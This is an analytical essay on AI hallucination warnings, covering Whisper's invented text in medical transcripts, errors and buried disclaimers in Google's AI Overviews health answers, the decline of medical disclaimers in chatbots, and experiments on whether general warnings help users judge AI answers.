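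The warning can weaken as other companies pass it on. Microsoft offers Whisper to its cloud customers, and its catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large* advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI recommends against such use. OpenAI's own wording mentions decision-making but not medicine, so a vendor can argue that its software only takes notes while the doctor makes the decisions.

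Nabla says it knew of the warning. A clinician would learn from its review requirement that notes can contain mistakes, but not that the software might add something nobody said. A doctor who expects misspelled drug names will check for those, but may not look for invented statements.

Patients are even further removed from developers' warnings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told the AP that when she took her child to the doctor, she refused to sign a form asking for permission to share audio of the visit with outside companies, including Microsoft's cloud business. The form gave her a choice about privacy, but a parent could read such a form closely without learning that transcription software can invent a symptom.

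Deaf people who depend on Whisper's captions are in a similar position, because they can't compare the text with the sound. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology program at Gallaudet University, told the AP that the fabrications are "hidden amongst all this other text".

OpenAI can't do much about this with a better model card, because doctors and patients deal with the vendor and the clinic instead. A clinic could add a sentence about invented text to its consent form and invite patients to read their notes. A vendor could keep the audio until the doctor has approved the note, then delete it. This would let the doctor check the note against the audio, with a modest loss of privacy.

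## Google's AI Overviews and the placement of health warnings

Google supplies the model, the page and the warning for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. It can therefore warn users directly, whereas OpenAI had to rely on hospitals and software vendors to pass on its warning about Whisper.

Google Search ranks and lists web pages. For some queries, a version of Google's Gemini model now also writes an answer that combines material from several pages and links to them. Readers see part of this answer and can click "Show more" for the rest. Google also offers AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search engine, which users have to click to enter. Users can't turn off either feature, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. People who would never ask a chatbot about their health can therefore get AI answers about it when they use Google.

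The search-marketing company Ahrefs analyzed 146 million results pages and found AI Overviews for 44.1 percent of medical queries, more than double the overall rate, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*.

When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, the feature became notorious for suggesting that people put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Google said it would narrow the range of queries that trigger a summary and refine how the feature works. Narrowing the range is a stronger measure than a warning, because a summary that doesn't appear can't mislead anyone. Most people could tell without help that the advice about eating rocks was wrong, but the errors the Guardian reported in 2026 were much harder to spot.

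### The Guardian's tests

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published the results of a range of health searches. It had asked charities, medical experts and patient groups to review the AI Overviews.

One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Specialists warned that this was the opposite of the usual advice and could increase patients' risk of dying from the disease, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect" and warned that patients who followed it might not be well enough for treatment. The pancreas helps digest food, so these patients presumably struggle to keep their weight up and need the calories. A reader who doesn't know this has little reason to question the advice, since it sounds like what doctors tell almost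 everyone else.

Another summary listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Mind, a mental health charity, said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as it could tell the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It said that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with its other search features, such as featured snippets (short excerpts from web pages). The complaint about screenshots is reasonable, because cropping can remove a link or a caution. But the Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so complete records are hard to get and a reader may not be able to bring back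 an answer to check it.

Google nevertheless removed some summaries. On 11 January the Guardian reported that two searches about the normal range for liver tests no longer produced a summary. Two days later the searches still showed only ordinary excerpts, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The earlier summaries had contained "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that someone with liver disease would rely on these numbers and delay follow-up care.

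Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Even if every number in the liver summaries were accurate and well sourced, the summaries could still be unsafe, because a range that is right for one patient can be wrong for another. A notice that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help much here, because the reader needs to know that the normal range depends on the patient.

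Google also removed the summaries only for particular phrasings. According to Android Authority, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out that a slightly different search, such as "lft reference range" (for "liver function test"), still brought up the same summary.

### Below "Show more"

Google had said that AI Overviews would tell people when it was important to seek expert advice or verify the information. On 16 February the Guardian's Andrew Gregory reported that readers saw no such warning when Google first showed them medical advice. According to his article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, which the Irish Examiner reprinted, readers had to click "Show more" and go to the very end of the longer answer to find a notice in smaller, lighter type. The notice began "This is for informational purposes only", followed by advice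 to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and ended "AI responses may include mistakes."

The notice is worded better than most general warnings because it includes an instruction as well as an admission. But readers see it only if they click for more and reach the end, and those readers are already taking some care. People who treat the first few sentences as a complete answer never see it, and they are probably the most likely to act without checking. Sonali Sharma, who studies medical AI at Stanford, told the Guardian that having a single summary at the top creates "a sense of reassurance that discourages further searching".

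Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the disclaimer to be the first thing people see, in type as large as the rest. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people use AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said people leave out relevant facts or misjudge their symptoms, so a correct answer to the question they typed can still be wrong for them. This reason for a warning would apply even if the model never hallucinated.

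Google didn't dispute the notice's placement or small size. A spokesperson said it was "inaccurate to suggest" that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice. The spokesperson said the overviews have "a clear disclaimer" and frequently mention seeking medical attention in the summary itself, when appropriate.

This is a fair point, because advice in the summary reaches people who never click, and it can name the symptom that should send someone to a hospital. But advice to see a doctor doesn't disclose that the summary may be false. Someone with pancreatic cancer already has a doctor, and could easily give up fatty food until the next appointment.

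The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, which covers tests from that same February, still describes a disclaimer under every AI answer. It is unclear whether Google has moved the health notice since. (How far such a notice protects Google in law is a separate matter, on which a Munich court ruled in May 2026.)

### How often the answers are right

The disclaimer "AI responses may include mistakes" does not indicate how many mistakes to expect. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often AI Overviews are wrong. Oumi ran the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA quiz through Google Search in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

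Oumi's software typed each question into Google, retried if no AI Overview appeared, expanded the answer and took a screenshot. It then downloaded the passages Google linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages. People checked a small sample of the two models' verdicts.

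| Share of AI Overviews | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Not fully supported, among the correct ones | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, among all | About 54% | 39% |

The last row combines the other two. In October, 85 percent of the overviews were correct, and the links fully supported 63 percent of those, or about 54 percent of all overviews. By February, accuracy had risen to 91 percent, but the answers were harder to confirm. The accuracy figures cover only the fact that each question asked for, because Oumi had no answer key for anything else in the overviews. In February, the linked passages supported 67 percent of all individual claims.

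A claim that the linked pages don't support can still be true, since the model may have picked it up in training or from a page that Google didn't link to. But the links are the reader's main way to check it, and OpenAI and Microsoft both recommend following such links. A reader who opens the page and can't find the fact has to start a new search or take the answer on trust.

Some of the errors would have been easy to catch this way. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to a page that lists him as a member. The links would have helped less when Google gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, because it drew on a Facebook post, a travel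 blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. As The Decoder explains, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so SimpleQA's questions are harder than average. They also test facts such as names and dates, which makes them a poor guide to health advice, which can be dangerous because of what it leaves out.

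The test doesn't support The Decoder's estimate that Google gives millions of wrong answers every hour, because the estimate applies an error rate from hard trivia to everything people search for. At Google's scale, though, even a far lower rate would produce an enormous number of wrong answers. The article points out a more important gap, which is that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

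The figures on support are less reliable than those on accuracy. Oumi couldn't see what text Google gave Gemini, which may have included other parts of the linked pages. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its checking model finds problems. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries from March and April, found that the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of 98,020 claims. That is a third of Oumi's rate, probably because the two teams used different queries and tests of support.

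### Warnings in the models' own words

A developer can also train the model to include a warning in its answer, so that users don't have to click a button to see it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measures how often models included such warnings.

Researchers collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. They also gave models that accept images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

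The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated outright that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. "Consult your physician" didn't count, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. They searched for typical disclaimer phrases and reviewed the answers manually.

| Year the models came out | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
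|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the decline in the table looks steady partly because of which models the researchers tested. The 2022 figure rests on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2 percent of its answers. If the 2024 figure of 7.5 percent is a plain average of the nine models, the other eight averaged little more than 1 percent, so most developers' models had almost stopped giving these warnings a year before the table suggests.

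The result for images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but this doesn't fit their figures for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave a disclaimer for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of the other images. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for 3.1 percent of the skin photographs. A plain average of the four models is about 10 percent, which is a decline of about half since 2023 rather than a fall almost to zero.

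The researchers also used a programming interface, which returns the model's text without the surrounding web page. Someone asking the same question on ChatGPT's website would still have seen the fixed line warning that it can make mistakes. According to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, no consistent, enforceable rule requires a medical disclaimer in the answer itself.

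### What counts as a warning

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and 97 percent of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in the Sharma study, but 89 percent of its answers in this one contained explicit or urgent advice to see a doctor. Both results can be right, because Reis and colleagues counted advice to see a doctor and Sharma and colleagues did not.

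Google defended AI Overviews by pointing to their advice to see a doctor, while its critics wanted an early and visible admission that the summary could be wrong.

All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent symptoms. But most answers to low-urgency questions from GPT-4o, Claude and Grok also recommended seeing a professional, even though the researchers had judged self-care or a delayed appointment to be enough. People who are told to see a professional for both a rash and a racing heart may start to ignore the advice.

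The most recent large count is from November 2026. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They wrote each of 19 cases in three ways, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it, and used a language model to classify the answers. It found advice to consult a professional in 85 percent of them, and a statement that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified in 11 percent. (The 85 percent is approximate. Human coders, working on a sample, found such advice in 74 percent and often disagreed with each other.)

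| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models from 2025 | Common medical searches | Model states that it isn't a professional | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues, July 2025 | Patients' own questions | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, November 2026 | Mental health cases | Advice to see a professional | 85% |
| Flathers and colleagues, November 2026 | Mental health cases | Model states that it isn't a doctor or isn't qualified | 11% |

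Mental health questions also attracted more disclaimers than most topics in the Sharma study, so the 11 percent doesn't show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025. The rate also varied widely between models. When the case was in the patient's own words, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in 91 percent of answers, Grok 4.6 in 40 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Overall, more than half of the 41 models gave one in fewer than 2 percent of their answers. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations.

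The type of question can matter just as much. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7 percent of mammogram answers from GPT-4o's May 2024 version and in none from its November version.

### Why models give fewer warnings

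The explanation that favors the developers is that better answers need fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, since models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), although the link wasn't statistically significant for X-rays or skin photographs alone. But newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so this correlation would appear even if developers had dropped the warnings for an unrelated reason.

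Other results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the Sharma study, gave a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its mental health answers but only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety, though it was hardly reliable enough on drug interactions to make disclaimers unnecessary. Accuracy also doesn't easily explain why Qwen 3.5 Plus gave patients a disclaimer in 91 percent of answers while the related Qwen 3.8 Max did so in only 4 percent.

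Pataranutaporn suspects a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers. He says in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that their absence makes people "less worried that this tool will hallucinate" and so increases usage. The market is large. In January 2026 OpenAI said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked it about health every week, and days later it launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records.

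But a commercial motive isn't evidence that companies chose to remove the warnings, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't see which design changes caused the decline. xAI's record also complicates the commercial explanation. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the Sharma study, while Grok 4.3 gave one in 56 percent of its answers to patients in the later audit. The two studies asked different questions, but a company that had removed warnings to win users would have had little reason to allow so many again.

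The warnings may also have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove them or to make the product sound more authoritative. The people who rank answers for training may prefer the ones without "I am an AI" in them, and training on those rankings would then remove the warnings at a different speed in each company's models. This would explain the large differences between models better than accuracy does. The effect on a patient could be much the same whether or not the removal was deliberate.

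Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the warning is more promising than including one in every answer, and models already give some cautions that fit the case. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 541 answers about generalized anxiety mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against the drug as a first choice, and the two exceptions came from older models. Such a caution, if correct, is more useful to a patient than a reminder that the software isn't a doctor.

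## Experiments on general warnings

General warnings are easy to test. Researchers randomly assign people to see AI answers with or without the warning, then compare what the two groups believe or do. The results so far are mixed. Warnings seem to help most when people have some way of telling a good answer from a bad one, although none of the experiments set out to test that.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

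Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran the most informative of these experiments. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave each four questions. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The other two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a glass jar shown in photographs. Participants first answered each question alone, then read advice from ChatGPT and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for correct answers at either stage.

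The advice came from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, but the researchers controlled its quality by preparing both good and bad advice for each question and giving participants one or the other at random. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the chatbot might not know the user's full context. That is an odd reason to give, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. The disclaimer didn't mention that the advice might simply be wrong. (Two more groups saw advice with uncertain words highlighted or with the final answer left out.)

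Bo and colleagues scored only the cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, because otherwise there was nothing to decide. Call the advice good if following it would have improved the answer, and bad if it wouldn't. The paper then defines three measures:

relative LLM reliance (RLR) = good advice followed / all good advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = bad advice rejected / all bad advice

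appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR)

1 − RSR is the share of bad advice that people followed, so the ratio compares how often they followed good advice with how often they followed bad advice. At a ratio of 1, they followed both equally often, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart.

On the LSAT questions, people without the disclaimer followed 66 percent of the good advice and 56 percent of the bad, a ratio of about 1.18. People with the disclaimer followed 71 percent of the good advice and 44 percent of the bad, a ratio of about 1.61. (The paper gives 1.17 and 1.62, presumably because it uses unrounded rates.) If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). Neither of the other two interventions significantly improved the ratio on either task.

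The jars needed a finer measure, because an estimate can move part of the way toward the advice. The paper uses the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400, reads advice of 800 and settles on 600 has moved half the distance to the advice, giving it a weight of 200/400, or 0.5. Bo and colleagues counted reliance in three ways: any movement toward the advice, movement of more than half the distance, and nearly the whole distance. The disclaimer didn't significantly change the ratio by any of these measures.

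The table applies the paper's rates to 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice. The last column adds the good advice people followed to the bad advice they rejected.

| Task, and what counts as reliance | Disclaimer | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | ARR | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, switching to the advised answer | No | 66 | 56 | 1.17 | 110 |
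| LSAT, switching to the advised answer | Yes | 71 | 44 | 1.62 | 127 |
| Jars, any movement | No | 91 | 85 | 1.07 | 106 |
| Jars, any movement | Yes | 91 | 78 | 1.17 | 113 |
| Jars, more than halfway | No | 80 | 61 | 1.32 | 119 |
| Jars, more than halfway | Yes | 74 | 53 | 1.38 | 121 |
| Jars, nearly all the way | No | 47 | 32 | 1.45 | 115 |
| Jars, nearly all the way | Yes | 39 | 21 | 1.91 | 118 |

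The last two rows show a weakness of the ratio. It rises from 1.45 to 1.91, but people make only three more right decisions in 200, because they reject more good advice as well as more bad. Someone who followed 10 of 100 good pieces of advice and 2 of 100 bad ones would have a ratio of 5 but make only 108 right decisions, fewer than the LSAT group with no disclaimer.

The LSAT result doesn't have this problem, since people followed more good advice and less bad advice. But it is fragile, because it rests on two questions and is one of only two significant results among the paper's twelve comparisons of the disclaimer with plain advice on these measures. With that many comparisons, one false positive would be unsurprising. The disclaimer group's final LSAT answers also weren't significantly more accurate. Across all four groups, people got 36 percent right on their own and 46 percent after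 reading the advice. They would have got 62 percent right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or ChatGPT had it.

### Why the disclaimer helped with logic but not with beans

Bo and colleagues suggest that effort explains the difference. On the LSAT, one extra sentence may have been just enough to interrupt people's habit of accepting the advice. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have taken the number it gave as a shortcut while others ignored it. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

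Another possible explanation is that participants could act on the disclaimer in only one of the tasks. The researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could verify an answer only by thinking again, which is useful on the LSAT. One LSAT question describes places where cyclists may ride off-road without a helmet. Cyclists there who always wear one have fewer collisions than those who wear one only on the road, yet making helmets compulsory everywhere doesn't reduce collisions. The best answer is that only very careful riders wear helmets when they don't have to. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer can reread the passage and see which option fits.

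Thinking again is much less useful for estimating the number of beans in a jar, because many of them are out of sight. A participant who takes the disclaimer seriously can do little except trust the suggested number less. People who saw the disclaimer gave the advice significantly less weight, and they did so whether it was good or bad, at least on the two stricter definitions of reliance.

The timings are weak evidence against this explanation. Rereading a passage should take time, but people shown the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who weren't.

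The two tasks may also differ less than the headline result suggests. The disclaimer cut the share of bad advice that people followed by 12 percentage points on the LSAT and by 7 to 11 points on the jars, depending on the definition. The tasks differ mainly in how the disclaimer affected people's use of good advice. People with the disclaimer followed 5 points more good advice on the LSAT and 0 to 8 points less on the jars, but none of those changes was significant. Bo and colleagues analyzed the tasks separately, so part of the contrast could be due to chance.

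GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong. The high error rate they chose is a bigger limitation. Suppose 95 percent of the advice were good and people responded to the disclaimer exactly as they did on the jars, using the "more than halfway" definition. The disclaimer, which helped slightly in the experiment, would then lower right decisions from about 78 to 73 in 100. On the LSAT it would still help, raising right decisions from about 65 to 70 in 100.

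Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The researchers acknowledge that this alone makes people think harder, and that many real users will go straight to the chatbot.

### Recognizing false answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers instead of using them. In January 2024 they showed 419 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. A third of the answers were true and had been checked by the researchers. The rest were subtly or blatantly false versions of the true answers, which the researchers had prompted the model to write. In one case, the subtle version changed the color white to a "pale violet hue", while the blatant version changed it to neon green and described it as a secret of the space agencies.

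Each answer shown to 212 of the participants carried a warning adapted from ChatGPT's own at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no warning. All participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Rating a false answer 1 or 2 counted as catching it.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Caught, no warning | Caught, warning |
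|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones. This is the best evidence that a general warning can make people more discerning and not just more doubtful. But the effect was small, and people who got the warning still missed about two in three of the subtle falsehoods. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than people who didn't get it, but they weren't significantly less willing to like or share those answers.

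The test was also easier than real use because every answer came with a question about its accuracy, which reminded even people without the warning to ask whether it was true. Someone using a chatbot to plan a trip gets no such reminder. A warning might therefore matter more in real use, because nothing else raises the question, or less, because the user is thinking about the trip.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes as conspicuous as the neon green one, so the result for subtle falsehoods is the better guide to them. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models' falsehoods to be about as believable, but they based this on a study of different sizes of GPT-2, a much older model.

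### Medical students and an article on economics

Neither of two later experiments with ChatGPT's newer warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", found an effect.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases with two possible diagnoses each. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Students switched in 15.3 percent of cases without the warning and 15.9 percent with it.

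The title claims more than the data support. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could therefore have halved or doubled the odds, and an experiment of this size might not have detected it. The students also hardly needed a warning, since they gave the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the usual figure in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning couldn't reduce it much further.

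The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad. The warning may have made some of them think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). The age of the model probably matters little, because the feedback always contradicted the student's diagnosis. The students' opinion of ChatGPT matters more, and that may change as the models improve.

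In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same warning on a persuasive article. They had the free version of ChatGPT, which was GPT-3.5 at the time, write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They edited the article and showed it to most of the 603 Americans in their first experiment. One of six groups saw the warning after the article. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

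The article shifted people's views, and the warning didn't detectably change the size of that shift (p = 0.638). The warning also didn't significantly lower their trust in AI-generated information (p = 0.109), though the evidence that it had no effect on trust is weak. Another group read a 174-word passage before the article, explaining that AI systems reflect human biases and produce falsehoods. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them just as much.

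The researchers suggest that readers of the passage were more skeptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument. Their second experiment, with 620 people, supports this. A 77-word note after the article told readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, and summarized the criticisms. The note significantly reduced the article's influence. When readers got both the passage and the note, the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the article.

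The first article was biased, but a biased argument isn't necessarily a hallucination. The second was much closer to one, because it described an invented professor presenting invented figures at an invented conference. However, the researchers tested the ChatGPT warning only on the first. GPT-3.5's age probably matters little, because people edited the text to make it clearer, and a newer model could presumably write something at least as persuasive.

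Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, surveyed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and found no clear link between disclaimers and the intention to seek a second opinion. Everyone saw the same 15 medical chatbot answers, seven of them with a disclaimer. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89 percent for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88 percent for answers without one. These figures are weak evidence of what disclaimers do, because the answers also differed in topic, accuracy and tone. For example, the answer with the 89 percent share also included the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, which may have alarmed people more than the disclaimer did.

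### A tutor that gave bad advice

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a disclaimer on real coursework in March and April 2024. They gave 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university access to a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment that earned bonus marks. For about half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". The model wrote the reminders itself, so the wording varied, but they count as a general warning because the researchers asked for one in every reply, whether or not the reply was correct.

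Students answered the first question on their own and then revised their answer with the AI tutor's help. On this question, the tutor tended to agree when students asked whether a particular option was correct. Revising lowered their scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answer rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

Students with the disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those without it. The researchers write that disclaimers "improved learners' performance", but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students with the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer of their answers, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The clearest difference was in the length of their messages to the tutor, which averaged 26 words, against 22 for the other students (p = 0.03), perhaps because the disclaimer prompted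 them to explain their questions more fully.

This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the others because the model made the errors itself and the marks were real. The model's age also limits this experiment the most. A current model would probably do better on the same question, and a student who kept a wrong answer because of the disclaimer would then lose marks.

Some students didn't think checking should be their job. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Many said they trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it, which could make a disclaimer at the end of a reply less effective.

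| Experiment | Participants | Source of the answers | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT and jars | 400, in four groups | GPT-4o, half good and half bad by design | "Remember to verify this information…" | Better reliance on the LSAT, no significant change in the ratio on the jars |
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 | GPT-3.5, two-thirds false by design | "The responses may contain inaccurate information…" | Caught more false answers; belief in true ones unchanged |
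| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 medical students | Feedback attributed to ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | No detectable effect on switching |
| Spearing and colleagues | 603, in six groups | GPT-3.5, edited by the researchers | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | No detectable effect on trust or on the article's influence |
| Bo and colleagues, AI tutor | 199 students | GPT-4, with its own errors | Reminder to verify, in varying words | Smaller loss of marks, not quite significant |

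These results are consistent with the idea that a warning helps only when people have some way to judge the answers themselves. The warning helped with the LSAT answers, which people could judge by reasoning, and with Nahar's answers, many of which they could judge by general knowledge. It didn't help with a jar of beans, a case written to fit two diagnoses, or an unfamiliar economic theory, where people had little basis for judging. But with so few experiments, other explanations fit nearly as well. For example, the two experiments that found no effect at all were also the two that used ChatGPT's newer warning.

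### The verdict of the 2026 review

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in their June 2026 review and conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures studied. Only three of the 18, the LSAT experiment and those by Kıyak and Spearing, tested such a warning. They leave out Nahar's experiment and the AI tutor study, whose results both lean in favor of warnings. To support their conclusion, they also cite Spearing's finding that people became more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the article. Spearing found this only with the 174-word passage. The one-line warning didn't significantly change people's skepticism or the article's influence on them.

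The review is also wrong to say, in a note on the paper, that the LSAT experiment provides the most direct evidence so far that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". Bo and colleagues didn't measure awareness. Their closest measure was how accurate participants afterward rated ChatGPT's advice, and the disclaimer didn't significantly lower those ratings. It did change behavior, by improving people's decisions on the LSAT, so if anything, the experiment suggests the opposite. The note is right that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, but it doesn't mention that the disclaimer was the exception.

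Even with these corrections, "weak and mixed" is a fair description of the evidence. The favorable results are small or only just significant, and each comes from a single session or assignment.

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for warnings about invented court cases follows the same idea. The review calls the evidence limited, and none of its 18 studies compared risky and safe kinds of content in the same experiment.

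It also reports that, in a study of 1,298 members of the public, three AI models working alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using those models identified one in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using whatever method they normally would. A warning that the models make mistakes wouldn't have helped people use them better.

### Trust after hallucinations

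Three of the experiments asked people what they thought of the system itself, and the warning did not significantly change how trustworthy or accurate they found it. Spearing's participants trusted AI-generated information about as much with the warning as without it, the students rated the tutor as equally trustworthy, and the LSAT group found ChatGPT's advice about equally accurate, though less helpful with the warning. These results offer some reassurance to companies that worry a one-line warning will scare off users.

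Encountering a hallucination seems to affect trust more, at least by people's own account. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 49 percent said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor decrease and 31 percent a significant loss.

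Some of the 49 percent whose trust stayed the same may never have noticed a hallucination, since only about two-thirds of the users said they had. Others had little trust to lose, like the respondent who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. The 49 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of users are unconcerned by hallucinations.

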